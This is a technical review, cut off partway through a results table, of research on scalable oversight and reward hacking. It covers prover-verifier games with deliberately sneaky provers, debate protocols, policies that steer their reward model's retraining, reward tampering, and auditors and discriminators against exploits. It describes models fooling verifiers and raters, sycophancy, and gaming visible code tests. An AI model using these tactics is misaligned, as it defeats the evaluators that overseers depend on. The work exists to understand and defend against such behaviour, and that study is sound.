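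The helpful prover became more accurate from round to round, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and were correct much more often. It was still less accurate than the model trained for correctness alone, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". The main human study collected about 16,000 judgements from 75 people, four of whom the researchers excluded for performing no better than chance.

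The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler, and people caught fewer of them in later rounds. This finding is weaker because it comes from a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the trend.

The verifier also became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained separate sneaky provers to attack it and counted the training steps until an attack succeeded. After the initial round, verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute withstood every attack of up to 8,000 steps. Verifiers with a thousandth of the compute remained vulnerable to some attacks until round 4.

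Training worked better when the provers' reward put convincing the verifier ahead of playing the assigned role. The more obvious reward put the role first, with a fixed penalty for any helpful solution that was wrong or sneaky solution that was right. Under that reward, the two provers developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the maths, which is the problem of tells again. Under the reward that put convincing the verifier first, a small classifier could hardly tell the two provers' solutions apart by the last round.

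Making the verifier as large as the prover didn't help. The prover performed well but wrote solutions that were hard to follow, and the verifier didn't become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier so similar to itself. Another possible reason is that a strong verifier can solve the problem itself and ignore the explanation. Their theorem, which again links verifier-first equilibria to completeness and soundness, doesn't rule this out, because a verifier that could solve every problem itself would satisfy both conditions even if the prover's reasoning were gibberish. Training against a small verifier makes solutions easier for people to read only if the verifier relies on the reasoning in roughly the way people do.

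### Separating the solution from the explanation

In the game, one model must both find the answer and make it easy to check. Kirchner and colleagues suggested splitting these jobs, and Kim and Lee did so in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (February 2026). They first train a solver for correctness alone and freeze it. A second model, the translator, then rewrites the solver's solution so that a verifier can check it. The translator must keep the solver's answer in its faithful role, while in its sneaky role it receives the true answer and argues for a different one.

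If the verifier commits first, every equilibrium provably has a faithful translator and a complete and sound verifier. Completeness now requires only that the verifier accept the translator's correct answers, so the protocol still works when the solver gets some problems wrong.

Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7b-chat as the solver and translator and Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier, and tested them on 1,024 grade-school maths problems.

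| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the loss of accuracy almost disappeared. But a translator that copied the solver's work unchanged would have lost no accuracy, so this result is less impressive than it looks. The ordinary game may also have done badly because its prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which Kim and Lee acknowledge could be a main cause of the gap. They report that the gap was much smaller in Kirchner and colleagues' work, where accuracy was about 60% in the game and 80% with correctness-only training.

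It is less clear whether the translations are easier to check. Kim and Lee found them generally shorter and better structured in later rounds, but didn't test them on people. Ease of checking matters because the solver is wrong on 43% of problems, and a faithful translator then has to present a wrong answer. In the theoretical game, the translator still gets more reward for making that answer convincing. In the experiment, Kim and Lee reversed the sign of this part of the reward whenever the solver was wrong, which should discourage the most persuasive defences of wrong answers.

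### When the prover should lead

The verifier can commit first in these games because a fixed check, such as dividing by a proposed factor, works against every prover, however powerful. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol for arguments that have no such check, and its analysis requires the prover to commit first. The paper first appeared in June 2025, and the July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem.

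Suppose a dishonest prover claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. The prover divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. One of the ten claims is false. Both sides can run a quick test showing that the number isn't prime, but neither can find the factor. An opponent who must name the false claim will usually guess wrong, and the prover can then divide the chosen range again. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

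In their protocol, the opponent is an estimator, which assigns probabilities to the claims instead of choosing one to attack. It can assign each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true while being certain that exactly one is false. This implies that the number is not prime, even though the estimator can't identify the false claim. The prover has to pick a claim and bet that the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. If the prover knows no more than the estimator and bets that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so it gains nothing on average. The debate continues on the claim the prover picked, and a human judges the final round.

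An honest prover can commit first because always giving correct answers succeeds against any estimator. The estimator's probabilities only have to be good enough that this particular prover can't find errors in them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct such an estimator from the prover's own strategy, using somewhat more computation than the prover does, so the prover's strategy has to be fixed first. If the estimator committed first, a prover with more computing power might find a factor, or some other error in the probabilities.

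This debate is zero-sum, so the order of play shouldn't matter if both sides can randomise freely, but the theorem doesn't allow for that. It guarantees a suitable estimator for each fixed prover, but not a single estimator, or a random mixture of estimators, that works for every prover.

A leading prover doesn't flood the zone here because its payoffs are different. It can argue for either answer, and if it always argues correctly, it earns an average reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the depth of the debate and $\rho$ measures how fragile the argument is. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. Against a suitable estimator, a prover that is correct only 60% of the time earns at most $0.6/\rho^{d+1}$, plus a small error term.

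Suppose the conclusion is that most studies of a drug found it effective, and two thirds of them did. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that $\rho$ is then 4, so at a depth of 3 the honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/256. If an argument has ten steps and fails when any one of them does, $\rho$ is 10 and the guarantee at the same depth is 1/10,000. The protocol is therefore better suited to conclusions with many independent pieces of evidence than to long chains of reasoning. An honest prover with only a fragile argument may lose, but the protection against dishonest provers holds even if $\rho$ measures fragility inaccurately.

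The theorem shows that a good estimator exists, but its construction can't be run, because every step needs true answers that would take exponential computation to find. Training would have to find the estimator another way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report no experiments, but they recommend several estimator updates for each prover update, which suits a prover that leads.

### How closely training follows the theorems

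Anil and colleagues used a similar schedule for the erasure channel, with five verifier updates for each prover update, although their theory favours a verifier that leads. They aimed for a Nash equilibrium because the derivatives needed to find a Stackelberg equilibrium take a lot of computation. This is a reasonable compromise in their game, where every verifier-first Stackelberg equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium. Researchers can look for a Nash equilibrium and then attack the frozen verifier to check whether the equilibrium they found is also a verifier-first one.

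Kirchner and colleagues' training looks more like the verifier-first game, since the verifier stays fixed while the prover trains against it. But each verifier is trained on past solutions, and its training doesn't account for how the next prover will adapt. If a verifier starts with 100 blind spots, and in each round the sneaky prover finds one that the next verifier's training removes, 95 remain after five rounds. The real verifiers seem to have generalised better than this, because they also became harder for separately trained attackers to fool. Kirchner and colleagues still say they have no formal guarantee of finding a Stackelberg equilibrium efficiently with neural networks.

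Hammond and Adam-Day's experiments have the same limitation. They fine-tuned GPT-4o as the prover and GPT-4o-mini as the verifier to judge whether short Python programs contained a bug. Letting the verifier question the prover over several turns raised accuracy by around 11% compared with a verifier trained alone. But the lone verifier also became much more accurate when they replaced some of its guesses with the true answers during training, so the game may not explain all of the gap. They didn't use the training methods that their theory recommends for finding Stackelberg equilibria.

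All of these experiments also relied on known answers to train the verifier. Where overseers most need help, they may have such answers only for easier problems, or not at all. The prover may also be more capable than any the verifier was trained against. Kirchner and colleagues define soundness only against provers from the same model family, so a verifier that meets their definition could still fail against a stronger successor.

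## How a policy steers the retraining of its evaluator

When developers retrain a reward model on a policy's own outputs, the policy's behaviour affects its future rewards, but ordinary training ignores this effect. Gauthier and colleagues argue that ignoring it leads policies to exploit their evaluators' mistakes, and they propose that training should account for it. Other researchers have argued that a learner should have no incentive to influence its own reward. Who is right depends largely on whether the policy can fool whoever labels its outputs.

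### The steering term

Suppose a policy can give a short, correct answer with a utility of 1 or a padded, useless one with a utility of 0. The reward model is very crude. It sees only an answer's length, which is 1 for the short answer and 2 for the padded one, and multiplies it by a single parameter $\phi$. The policy pads with probability $p$, and the developers fit $\phi$ to the true utilities of its answers by least squares. The best fit is

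$$\phi^*(p)=\frac{1-p}{1+3p}.$$

If the policy pads half the time, $\phi^*$ is 0.2, so the short answer scores 0.2 and the padded one 0.4. A policy that takes these scores as fixed will pad more often. Refitting then lowers $\phi$, but the padded answer still scores twice as much as the short one, so the policy keeps increasing its padding until it always pads. Its reward and utility are then both zero.

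A policy that anticipated the refitting would maximise its average reward after the refit, $(1-p^2)/(1+3p)$, which is largest when it never pads. At $p=0.5$, the derivative of this average has two parts:

$$\underbrace{0.2}_{\text{padded answers score more}}\;\underbrace{-\,0.96}_{\text{padding lowers }\phi}\;=\;-0.76.$$

Gauthier and colleagues derive the general version. The policy, with parameters $\theta$, is the leader, and the reward model, with parameters $\phi$, is a follower that refits completely after every change in the policy. The leader's objective is $F(\theta)=J(\theta,\phi^*(\theta))$, where $J$ is the usual average reward minus the KL penalty. Implicit differentiation gives

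$$\nabla F(\theta)=\underbrace{\nabla_\theta J}_{\text{usual policy gradient}}+\underbrace{\left(\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_\phi J}_{\text{steering term}}.$$

Standard repeated RLHF uses only the usual policy gradient.

### What each answer contributes

An influence function measures how much a model's fitted parameters would move if one training example counted slightly more. For a prompt $q$ and answer $a$ with training loss $\ell$, it is

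$$I(q,a)=-H^{-1}\nabla_\phi\,\ell(q,a),$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the reward model's total loss. Gauthier and colleagues show that the full gradient is an ordinary policy gradient with a different reward:

$$\tilde r(q,a)=r(q,a)+\bigl\langle \bar g,\,I(q,a)\bigr\rangle.$$

The vector $\bar g$ describes how the policy's average reward changes with each parameter of the reward model. An answer therefore earns a bonus if training the reward model on it would raise the policy's average reward.

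In the padding example at $p=0.5$, $H$ is 2.5 and $\bar g$ is the average length, 1.5.

| Answer | Reward | Influence on $\phi$ | Steering bonus | Effective reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Padded | 0.4 | −0.32 | −0.48 | −0.08 |

The bonus reverses the ranking, but the short answer earns it for raising $\phi$, not for being honest. A higher $\phi$ raises the score of every answer, including the padded one.

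### Alignment collapse

Without the steering term, training can lead to what Gauthier and colleagues call "alignment collapse". The policy moves towards answers that the reward model overrates, and retraining the reward model on those answers fails to correct its errors or even reinforces them. By the time retraining has lowered one inflated score, the policy may have moved to other answers that the reward model overrates.

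They prove that a reward model can also stay wrong while scoring every answer it receives correctly. Suppose an answer is a point in the plane, and its utility is $10e^{-0.3d^2}$, where $d$ is its distance from the ideal point $(2,0)$. The reward model is linear, $r(y)=w\cdot y$, and its small initial weights point in a slightly wrong direction, $(1,0.5)$. The policy maximises $w\cdot y-0.1\lVert y\rVert^2$, so its answer is always $y=5w$.

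Each retraining step changes $w$ only in the direction of the latest answer, which already lies in the direction of $w$. Retraining can therefore change the length of $w$ but not its direction. With small steps, the process settles about 3.7 units from the origin, at a utility of 2.7, although a point 1.8 units out on the same line has a utility of 7.9.

The reward model gives the final answer the correct score but misestimates how utility changes for answers near it. The policy never produces an answer that would reveal this error.

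### Foresighted policy optimisation

The proposed remedy, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), adds the steering bonus to the policy's objective, multiplied by a coefficient $\gamma$. The exact bonus requires inverting a huge Hessian, so Gauthier and colleagues simplify it. They replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, use the reward model's current parameters instead of its best response, and count only an answer's effect on its own score. If the reward model minimises half the squared error against true utility $U$, the relaxed correction is

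$$-(r-U)\,\lVert\nabla_\phi r\rVert^2.$$

This lowers the payoff for answers that the reward model overrates and raises it for those that it underrates.

Nobody can normally look up $U$, so a third version estimates the correction from the reward model's history. Retraining on an answer moves the answer's score towards its label, so a falling score suggests that the reward model had overrated the answer.

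| Version | Correction | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | $\langle\bar g, I\rangle$ | True utility and an inverse Hessian |
| Relaxed | $-(r-U)\lVert\nabla_\phi r\rVert^2$ | True utility |
| Lookahead | $r_t-r_{t-1}$ | Two successive reward models |

For reward models that learn from comparisons, the error $r-U$ becomes the difference between the predicted and true probabilities that a judge prefers one answer to another. The lookahead version estimates this difference from the change in the gap between the two answers' scores.

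The relaxed version gives the policy more than foresight. If $k=\gamma\lVert\nabla_\phi r\rVert^2$, the reward plus the correction equals

$$(1-k)\,r+k\,U.$$

When $k=1$, the reward model drops out of the policy's objective, leaving only true utility. In one of Gauthier and colleagues' simulations, with a linear reward model and 50-dimensional answers, $k$ is 1.2 at the ideal answer, so the objective there weights true utility by 1.2 and the learned reward by −0.2. As expected, this policy ends up near the ideal answer, while the standard policy drifts away.

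### When collapse occurs in simulation

The main simulation used ten-dimensional answers, with utility peaking at 10, and ran for 4,000 rounds. The reward model was a neural network with two layers of 32 units. In each round, the policy took 15 gradient steps, and the reward model then trained on the 50 latest answers, five of them new. Standard training approached the best answer and then drifted away, while relaxed FPO reached it. This result held across five random seeds, but the relaxed FPO policy also had access to true utility through the correction.

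Changes to the reward model could prevent much of the collapse without any foresight. Standard training largely avoided it when the reward model's layers had 256 units instead of 32. Enlarging the store of answers to 500 didn't help consistently, but keeping every answer since the start brought standard training close to the best answer. These results are consistent with the steering term, which depends on errors that remain after refitting. If the reward model can fit every label exactly, each influence is zero and the policy can't steer the retraining.

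Wolf and colleagues ran repeated RLHF on a small language model without a steering term, and results improved over the rounds, though the theory of collapse might suggest a decline. In the first round, heavy optimisation drove the simulated judge's scores below zero. By the fourth round, scores stayed positive under similar optimisation when each round restarted the policy from the original fine-tuned model. Pooling the preference data from all rounds worked best.

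Their one clear failure resembles Gauthier and colleagues' set-up more closely. When the policy continued from its previous parameters and the reward model trained on a fixed-size sample of past data, the policy overoptimised again in the second round. Its average score from the judge didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Restarting the policy seems to matter because it discards bad learned behaviour that a better reward model may not be able to undo.

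### The language-model experiment

Gauthier and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, for 500 iterations with one prompt each. For each prompt, the policy wrote eight candidate answers of up to 32 tokens. Standard training picked the candidate with the highest reward, while FPO picked the one with the highest sum of reward and correction. Both methods then trained the policy to make the chosen answer more likely and trained the reward model on a comparison between that answer and a reference answer.

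They tested the results on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, judged pairs of answers without labels showing which system wrote each one.

| Comparison | Wins for first | Wins for second | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 |
| Lookahead FPO against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 |
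| Relaxed FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 |

Relaxed FPO won 63% of its comparisons with standard training, excluding ties, and lookahead FPO won 55%. The lookahead result is fragile because its p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. Each method also had only one training run, and the test doesn't account for differences between runs. General knowledge hardly changed, and all three models scored about 49% on the MMLU benchmark.

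The relaxed version's advantage may come mostly from the correction keeping the policy close to its starting point, rather than from foresight. The experiment measured "true utility" as how probable an answer was according to a frozen copy of the original Llama model. Relaxed FPO used that measure when choosing answers, and standard training didn't. The published comparisons don't include the original model, so they can't rule out this explanation. They also don't show that standard training made the model worse, as it would have to for the result to count as collapse.

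The judge's instructions to punish confident falsehoods may also have helped, since the relaxed model sometimes declined to answer. When asked what percentage of the brain people use, it responded that it couldn't provide that information, while the standard model answered 2%.

The lookahead version is a better test because it didn't use the frozen model's judgements when choosing answers. Its estimate of whether the reward model was overconfident had the right sign about 93% of the time, and it changed the chosen answer in 224 of the 500 iterations. So the approximation did roughly what its designers intended, though the benefit was small.

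The set-up also departed from the theory's assumptions. Gauthier and colleagues trained only the reward model's final layer, and both models updated once every four iterations, so each made about 125 updates. A reward model that changes this slowly is unlikely to be near its best response to each new policy. The theory also assumes strong convexity, which guarantees that the reward model has a single best fit. In the ten-dimensional simulation, this assumption failed at all 81 points Gauthier and colleagues checked. The relaxed correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the inverse-Hessian formula, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96, but without convexity that formula may not describe the true response either.

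### Whose judgement foresight follows

All the corrections above pull the policy towards the labels that the reward model learns from. A simple argument shows how far this goes. Suppose a reward model minimises squared error against labels $V$ on the policy's own outputs, and can add the same constant to every score without penalty. At the best fit, no change in that constant reduces the error, so the average score must equal the average label:

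$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[r_{\phi^*}\bigr]=\mathbb{E}[V],\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad F(\theta)=\mathbb{E}[V]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

A policy with perfect foresight ends up maximising the average label minus the KL penalty, however crude the reward model is. The reward model's blind spots no longer matter if the labels are true utilities, but the policy will maximise a rater's impressions if those are what the labels record.

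Suppose a policy has three possible answers, one honest, one padded and one misleading, and $k$ is 0.6 for each. The rater judges the honest and padded answers correctly but is deceived by the misleading one.

| Answer | Reward | True utility | Rater's label | Score corrected towards utility | Score corrected towards label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Padded | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
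| Misleading | 1.5 | 0 | 4 | 0.6 | 3.0 |

Without foresight, the policy chooses the padded answer. Correcting towards true utility makes it choose the honest answer, but correcting towards the rater's label makes it choose the misleading one. In both cases the formula raises the payoff for answers that the reward model has underrated, and the reward model has underrated the misleading answer relative to the label the rater will give it.

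Ordinary training offers only limited protection here. If the policy happened to produce the misleading answer a few times, the rater would give it 4 and the reward model would soon score it highly. Ordinary training doesn't encourage the policy to try that answer until then, but foresight gives it an incentive to find answers that will fool the rater before the reward model has learned to favour them.

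Gauthier and colleagues' paper describes a foresighted policy as self-correcting. But it also describes a bonus for outputs that push the reward model to overestimate them, and calls sycophancy an optimal strategy for a policy that can steer its reward model. The self-correcting account assumes that labels reflect true utility. In practice, developers have only raters' labels, and the foresighted policy follows whatever the reward model learned from those labels.

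Accurate labels don't always make foresight helpful. In Anil and colleagues' game, the verifier learned from correct answers, but foresight still led the prover to send only blank messages. The prover couldn't raise the average label because its messages didn't affect whether a claim was true. Foresight helps when the policy can raise the average label and the only way to do so is to produce better outputs.

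### Arguments against any incentive to influence the reward

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study agents that learn a reward function while trying to maximise it. They call the learning process "riggable" if the agent's behaviour can change which reward function it learns on average. In their example, a child can ask either parent whether to become a banker, which would earn a reward of 10, or a doctor, which would earn 1. The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", so the child asks the mother.

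Now suppose that asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 1 under either reward function. The child still asks her, because 9 is more than 1, but loses a point for nothing whether banking or medicine is the right career. A riggable process can thus lead an agent to choose an action that is sure to lose reward under every reward function it might learn.

An agent may also avoid learning. In a simulation where both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoided them and went straight for the banker's money. It still gave the two careers equal odds and valued this outcome at 4.9. The outcome was worth −0.1 under the reward function that either parent would have given it.

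By this definition, the reward model in the padding example is riggable, since the policy can move $\phi$ anywhere between 0 and 1. Yet the policy that fully exploits this never pads. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process leads to guaranteed losses under some relabelling of its reward functions, but the labelling in use may be a different one. Riggability is therefore a vulnerability that does not always cause harm.

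Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to have the agent maximise the reward function it would have learned under a fixed default policy. In RLHF, this could mean training the reward model only on the reference model's answers. The policy could then no longer steer the reward model, but the reward model would get no data on the policy's new behaviour, which repeated RLHF is meant to provide. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

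A less drastic option is for the agent to ignore future changes to its reward function. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) shows that an agent has no reason to influence its future reward function if it plans as though its current one will last. This requires that the reward function affects only the agent's own choices and that rewards depend only on the state of the world. In the paper's example, a user wants diamonds, but the agent's initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. A standard agent rewrites its reward function to value both and collects everything. An agent that ignores future changes neither tampers with the function nor avoids the user who will correct it. Standard RLHF also leaves out the steering term.

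Everitt and colleagues also describe a safe kind of foresight, in which an agent treats feedback as evidence about a fixed, intended reward instead of as the reward itself. The agent then has reason to influence the feedback only to make it more informative. It gains nothing by fooling a rater, because a rating obtained by deception is not evidence of what the rater wants. But its designers have to give it a correct model of how people produce feedback, including feedback that the agent has corrupted. FPO has no such model and treats the labels as accurate.

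### Foresight that developers didn't intend

Leaving out the steering term doesn't guarantee that a policy won't steer its evaluator's retraining. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes incentives that exist from those that a training method can act on. A news recommender that predicts clicks could improve its accuracy by making its readers more predictable. If training rewards only the accuracy of the current prediction, this incentive is present but hidden.

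Krueger and colleagues tested how well such incentives stay hidden. In one test, an agent could give up half a point now to gain a full point in the next round, but its training counted only the current round. Ordinary training passed the test by almost never making this investment. Agents often failed when the researchers added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and repeatedly replaces the worst with copies of the best. Selection favoured learners that had invested earlier, even though no individual learner's training rewarded investment. Even without selection, Q-learning, a common algorithm, failed in three of five runs because its current action was correlated with its previous one.

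In a simulated news service, population-based training made the recommender more accurate but also changed readers' interests faster and further. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own earlier influence, largely fixed the problem in simple tests but didn't work in the news service.

Developers who keep whichever RLHF recipe earns the highest final reward apply the same kind of selection. If the final reward model learned from gullible raters, the winning recipe could be the one that misled them most. Developers could reduce this risk by comparing recipes using a separate evaluator that was not trained on any of the policies' outputs.

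Krueger and colleagues don't regard all such influence as bad. A collision warning is meant to make its own prediction false by changing what drivers do. But influence is harder to judge when it changes people's preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences can change, and finds each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious. Gauthier and colleagues' derivation avoids this difficulty by assuming each output's label stays the same. If a policy's answers gradually changed its raters' standards, the full gradient would include another term for that effect.

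### When to give a policy foresight

The case for FPO is strongest when labels are reliable but scarce. If developers could easily get a reliable label for every output, they could use the labels as the reward and wouldn't need a reward model. With only a few labels, they need one to generalise, and foresight can discourage the policy from exploiting the reward model's errors. Formal proofs checked by experts might be a suitable case.

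Armstrong and colleagues' caution is more persuasive when the policy can fool its raters. Using a larger reward model, training it on data from every round and restarting the policy each round all reduced exploitation in the experiments above, and none of these measures rewards the policy for influencing its raters. Neither they nor foresight will correct the raters' own mistakes.

Gauthier and colleagues' experiments don't test the case where labels can be wrong. Their simulations use true utility as the label, and their language-model experiment treats the frozen model's judgement as true by definition. A more informative experiment would train the reward model on labels from a rater with known weaknesses, use a more reliable judge for the final evaluation, and measure whether lookahead FPO finds those weaknesses sooner than standard training does.

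## Experiments with evaluators that change during training

In repeated RLHF, the reward model changes only between rounds. Several recent methods change the evaluator while the policy is training, so that exploits have less time to become common. If labels matter as much as the theory of steering suggests, changing the evaluator should help only when the changes add correct information about the policy's new behavior.

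### Updating a reward model with checked answers

Mathematics is the easiest case, because a program can confirm many correct answers. In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model that compares a solution with a reference answer, and kept updating it as the policy trained. Each update paired a solution from the policy that a rule-based checker had accepted with a version that a language model had rewritten to reach a wrong answer. The checker recognised only 63% of correct solutions, but 96% of the solutions it accepted were correct.

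They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, and averaged its accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Source of reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.9% |
| Fixed reward model | 38.9% |
| Reward model updated during training | 58.0% |
| Rule-based checker alone | 57.5% |

With the fixed reward model, rewards jumped to nearly 1 after about 120 steps while accuracy collapsed. When the reward model was updated during training, rewards stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept improving. A second small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, showed the same pattern.

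The updates clearly prevented the collapse, but the updated reward model beat the checker that supplied its labels by only half a point. It also never learned from the policy's actual exploits, because all its examples of wrong answers were made by rewriting correct solutions. Reliable information about good answers was apparently enough to prevent the collapse here.

### An auditor trained against an opponent

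Most tasks have no such checker. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) leaves the reward model fixed and adds a second evaluator, the auditor. This is a small network that takes the reward model's internal activations as input and estimates the probability $A$ that an answer is genuinely good.

Training has two stages. In the first, a policy called the Hacker learns to earn high rewards while escaping the auditor, and the auditor learns to recognise the Hacker's answers. In the second, Beigi and colleagues freeze the auditor and train a new policy on the reward

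$$R_{\text{gated}}=R\cdot A^{\gamma},$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score and $\gamma$ is 2 or 3. On a test set of high-scoring answers, the auditor's average confidence was 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits. With $\gamma=2$, two answers with those confidences and a raw score of 0.9 would earn 0.71 and 0.04. The formula needs positive scores, because multiplying a negative score by a small number would raise it.

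The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming is how often it exploits the visible tests instead of solving the problem.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Code gaming | Solved on held-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Standard RLHF | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
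| RLHF with a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Frozen auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The auditor also cut the average length of answers on a summarising task from 341 tokens to 157, close to the 142 before RLHF. Results for Llama-2-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B were similar. The auditor's runs included a KL penalty, so the third row may be a fairer baseline than the second, but the improvement over it is still large. Even with the auditor, code gaming was nearly five times as common as before RLHF.

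The comparison between the auditor and the retrained reward model is especially useful because both learned from the same Hacker's answers. The auditor more likely did better because it had practised against an opponent that kept adapting to it, or because the reward model's internal activations contain information that the final score discards, than for the reason Beigi and colleagues give. They say that a policy can eventually get round a one-off repair, while the auditor acts continuously. This doesn't explain the auditor's advantage, because the auditor is also frozen while the new policy trains, and the retrained reward model also scores every answer.

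The published figures for the auditor's reliability are hard to reconcile. On high-scoring answers, it made each kind of error 4% to 9% of the time. Elsewhere, its chance of rating a random genuine answer above a random exploit was 0.79 to 0.84, depending on the task. Error rates of 4% to 9% would imply a chance of at least 0.85, so the figures must come from different sets of answers, and the auditor probably does worse on some kinds of answers than others. The method also needs access to the reward model's activations, and Beigi and colleagues note that it may miss failures caused by mistakes in the original preference data.

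### A discriminator for live music

In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a model to accompany a live melody with chords. It has to choose each chord before receiving the melody note that goes with it. Fixed reward models score how well the chords fit the melody, and fixed rules penalise faults such as long silences. Policies trained on these rewards alone tended to repeat a few safe chords. One musician who played with such a system complained that "it just keeps giving me the same two chords".

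To discourage this, Wu and colleagues added a discriminator, as in a GAN. While the policy trains, the discriminator learns to distinguish the policy's chord sequences from those in real songs. The policy receives an extra reward of $-\log(1-D)$, where $D$ is the probability the discriminator assigns to a sequence being real.

| System | Harmony | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of songs, no reinforcement learning | 0.368 | 29.5 |
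| Reinforcement learning without discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 |
| Reinforcement learning with discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 |
| Real songs | 0.727 | 27.9 |

Harmony is the share of the time that the melody note belongs to the chord, and diversity is roughly the number of distinct patterns in the chords. Over three training runs with each method, the gain in diversity was well above the variation between runs, but the gain in harmony was only slightly above it. The diversity measure also uses part of one of the reward models, so it isn't fully independent of training.

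Twelve experienced musicians then played with three of the systems. They gave the one with the discriminator the highest average ratings for harmony, speed of adaptation and their own sense of control. Its ratings for adaptation and control were significantly higher than those of ReaLchords, an earlier system trained by reinforcement learning without a discriminator. But ReaLchords was also trained on less varied data and without a term that rewards randomness, so the ratings don't isolate the discriminator's effect.

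### Keeping the two sides at similar speeds

An evaluator that learns during training can improve too quickly for the policy to learn from it. With the music reward, if the discriminator is almost certain that every sequence is fake, rewards differ little between sequences. Raising $D$ from 0.01 to 0.02 increases the reward by only about 0.01, whereas raising it from 0.60 to 0.61 increases the reward by about 0.025. If the evaluator learns too slowly, the policy settles into an exploit that the evaluator can't yet recognise.

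Both teams use nearly the same schedule. For the first 200 steps, the evaluator updates once for every five policy updates. After that, it updates only when the policy is fooling it. Beigi and colleagues' auditor updates when its average confidence in the Hacker's recent answers is above 0.5. The music discriminator updates when its average reward to the policy over three updates exceeds 1, which corresponds to a $D$ of about 0.63.

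Under this rule, the discriminator updated 40 times in the first 200 policy updates and 27 times in the next 800. It updated much less often than the policy, but its peak learning rate was 180 times as high, so neither was clearly slower in the sense that determines which one leads.

The auditor has two further safeguards. It keeps retraining on up to 1,000 answers that once fooled it, so that the Hacker can't succeed by returning to an earlier trick. The Hacker also trains against a slowly changing copy of the auditor. Each update moves the copy 0.5% of the way towards the current auditor, so it takes about 140 updates to close half of any gap.

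Beigi and colleagues varied the timing and measured how well the finished auditor protected a new policy:

| Hacker updates per auditor update | Sycophancy | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40.6% | 24.1% |
| 5 | 36.4% | 18.4% |
| 7 | 36.1% | 19.2% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 22.2% |

Skipping the 200-step warm-up resulted in 40.5% sycophancy and 25.5% code gaming, about as harmful as using the fastest auditor. These are moderate losses, and every setting in the table still did better than retraining the reward model. The experiment supports keeping the two sides roughly in balance but doesn't show that training fails outside a narrow range.

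Wu and colleagues varied the weight of the discriminator's reward instead. Doubling it lowered harmony from 0.497 to 0.456, as training pushed the policy more toward sounding like real songs and less toward fitting the melody.

### Penalties written during training

A third approach leaves the reward model unchanged and adds written rules as problems appear. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Dynalize. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent answers, looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to reward, and adds at most one new penalty to a list. A smaller model checks every answer against the list, and each penalty that applies subtracts 0.5 points from the policy's reward. Dynalize removes a penalty once none of the checked answers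 trigger it.

The experiments trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for 200 steps on two tasks that programs can't grade, counselling and writing short stories. The counselling benchmark, MindEval, rates simulated conversations from 1 to 6, and the writing benchmark, EQ-Bench, gives scores from 0 to 100.

| Task and reward | Best score during training | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
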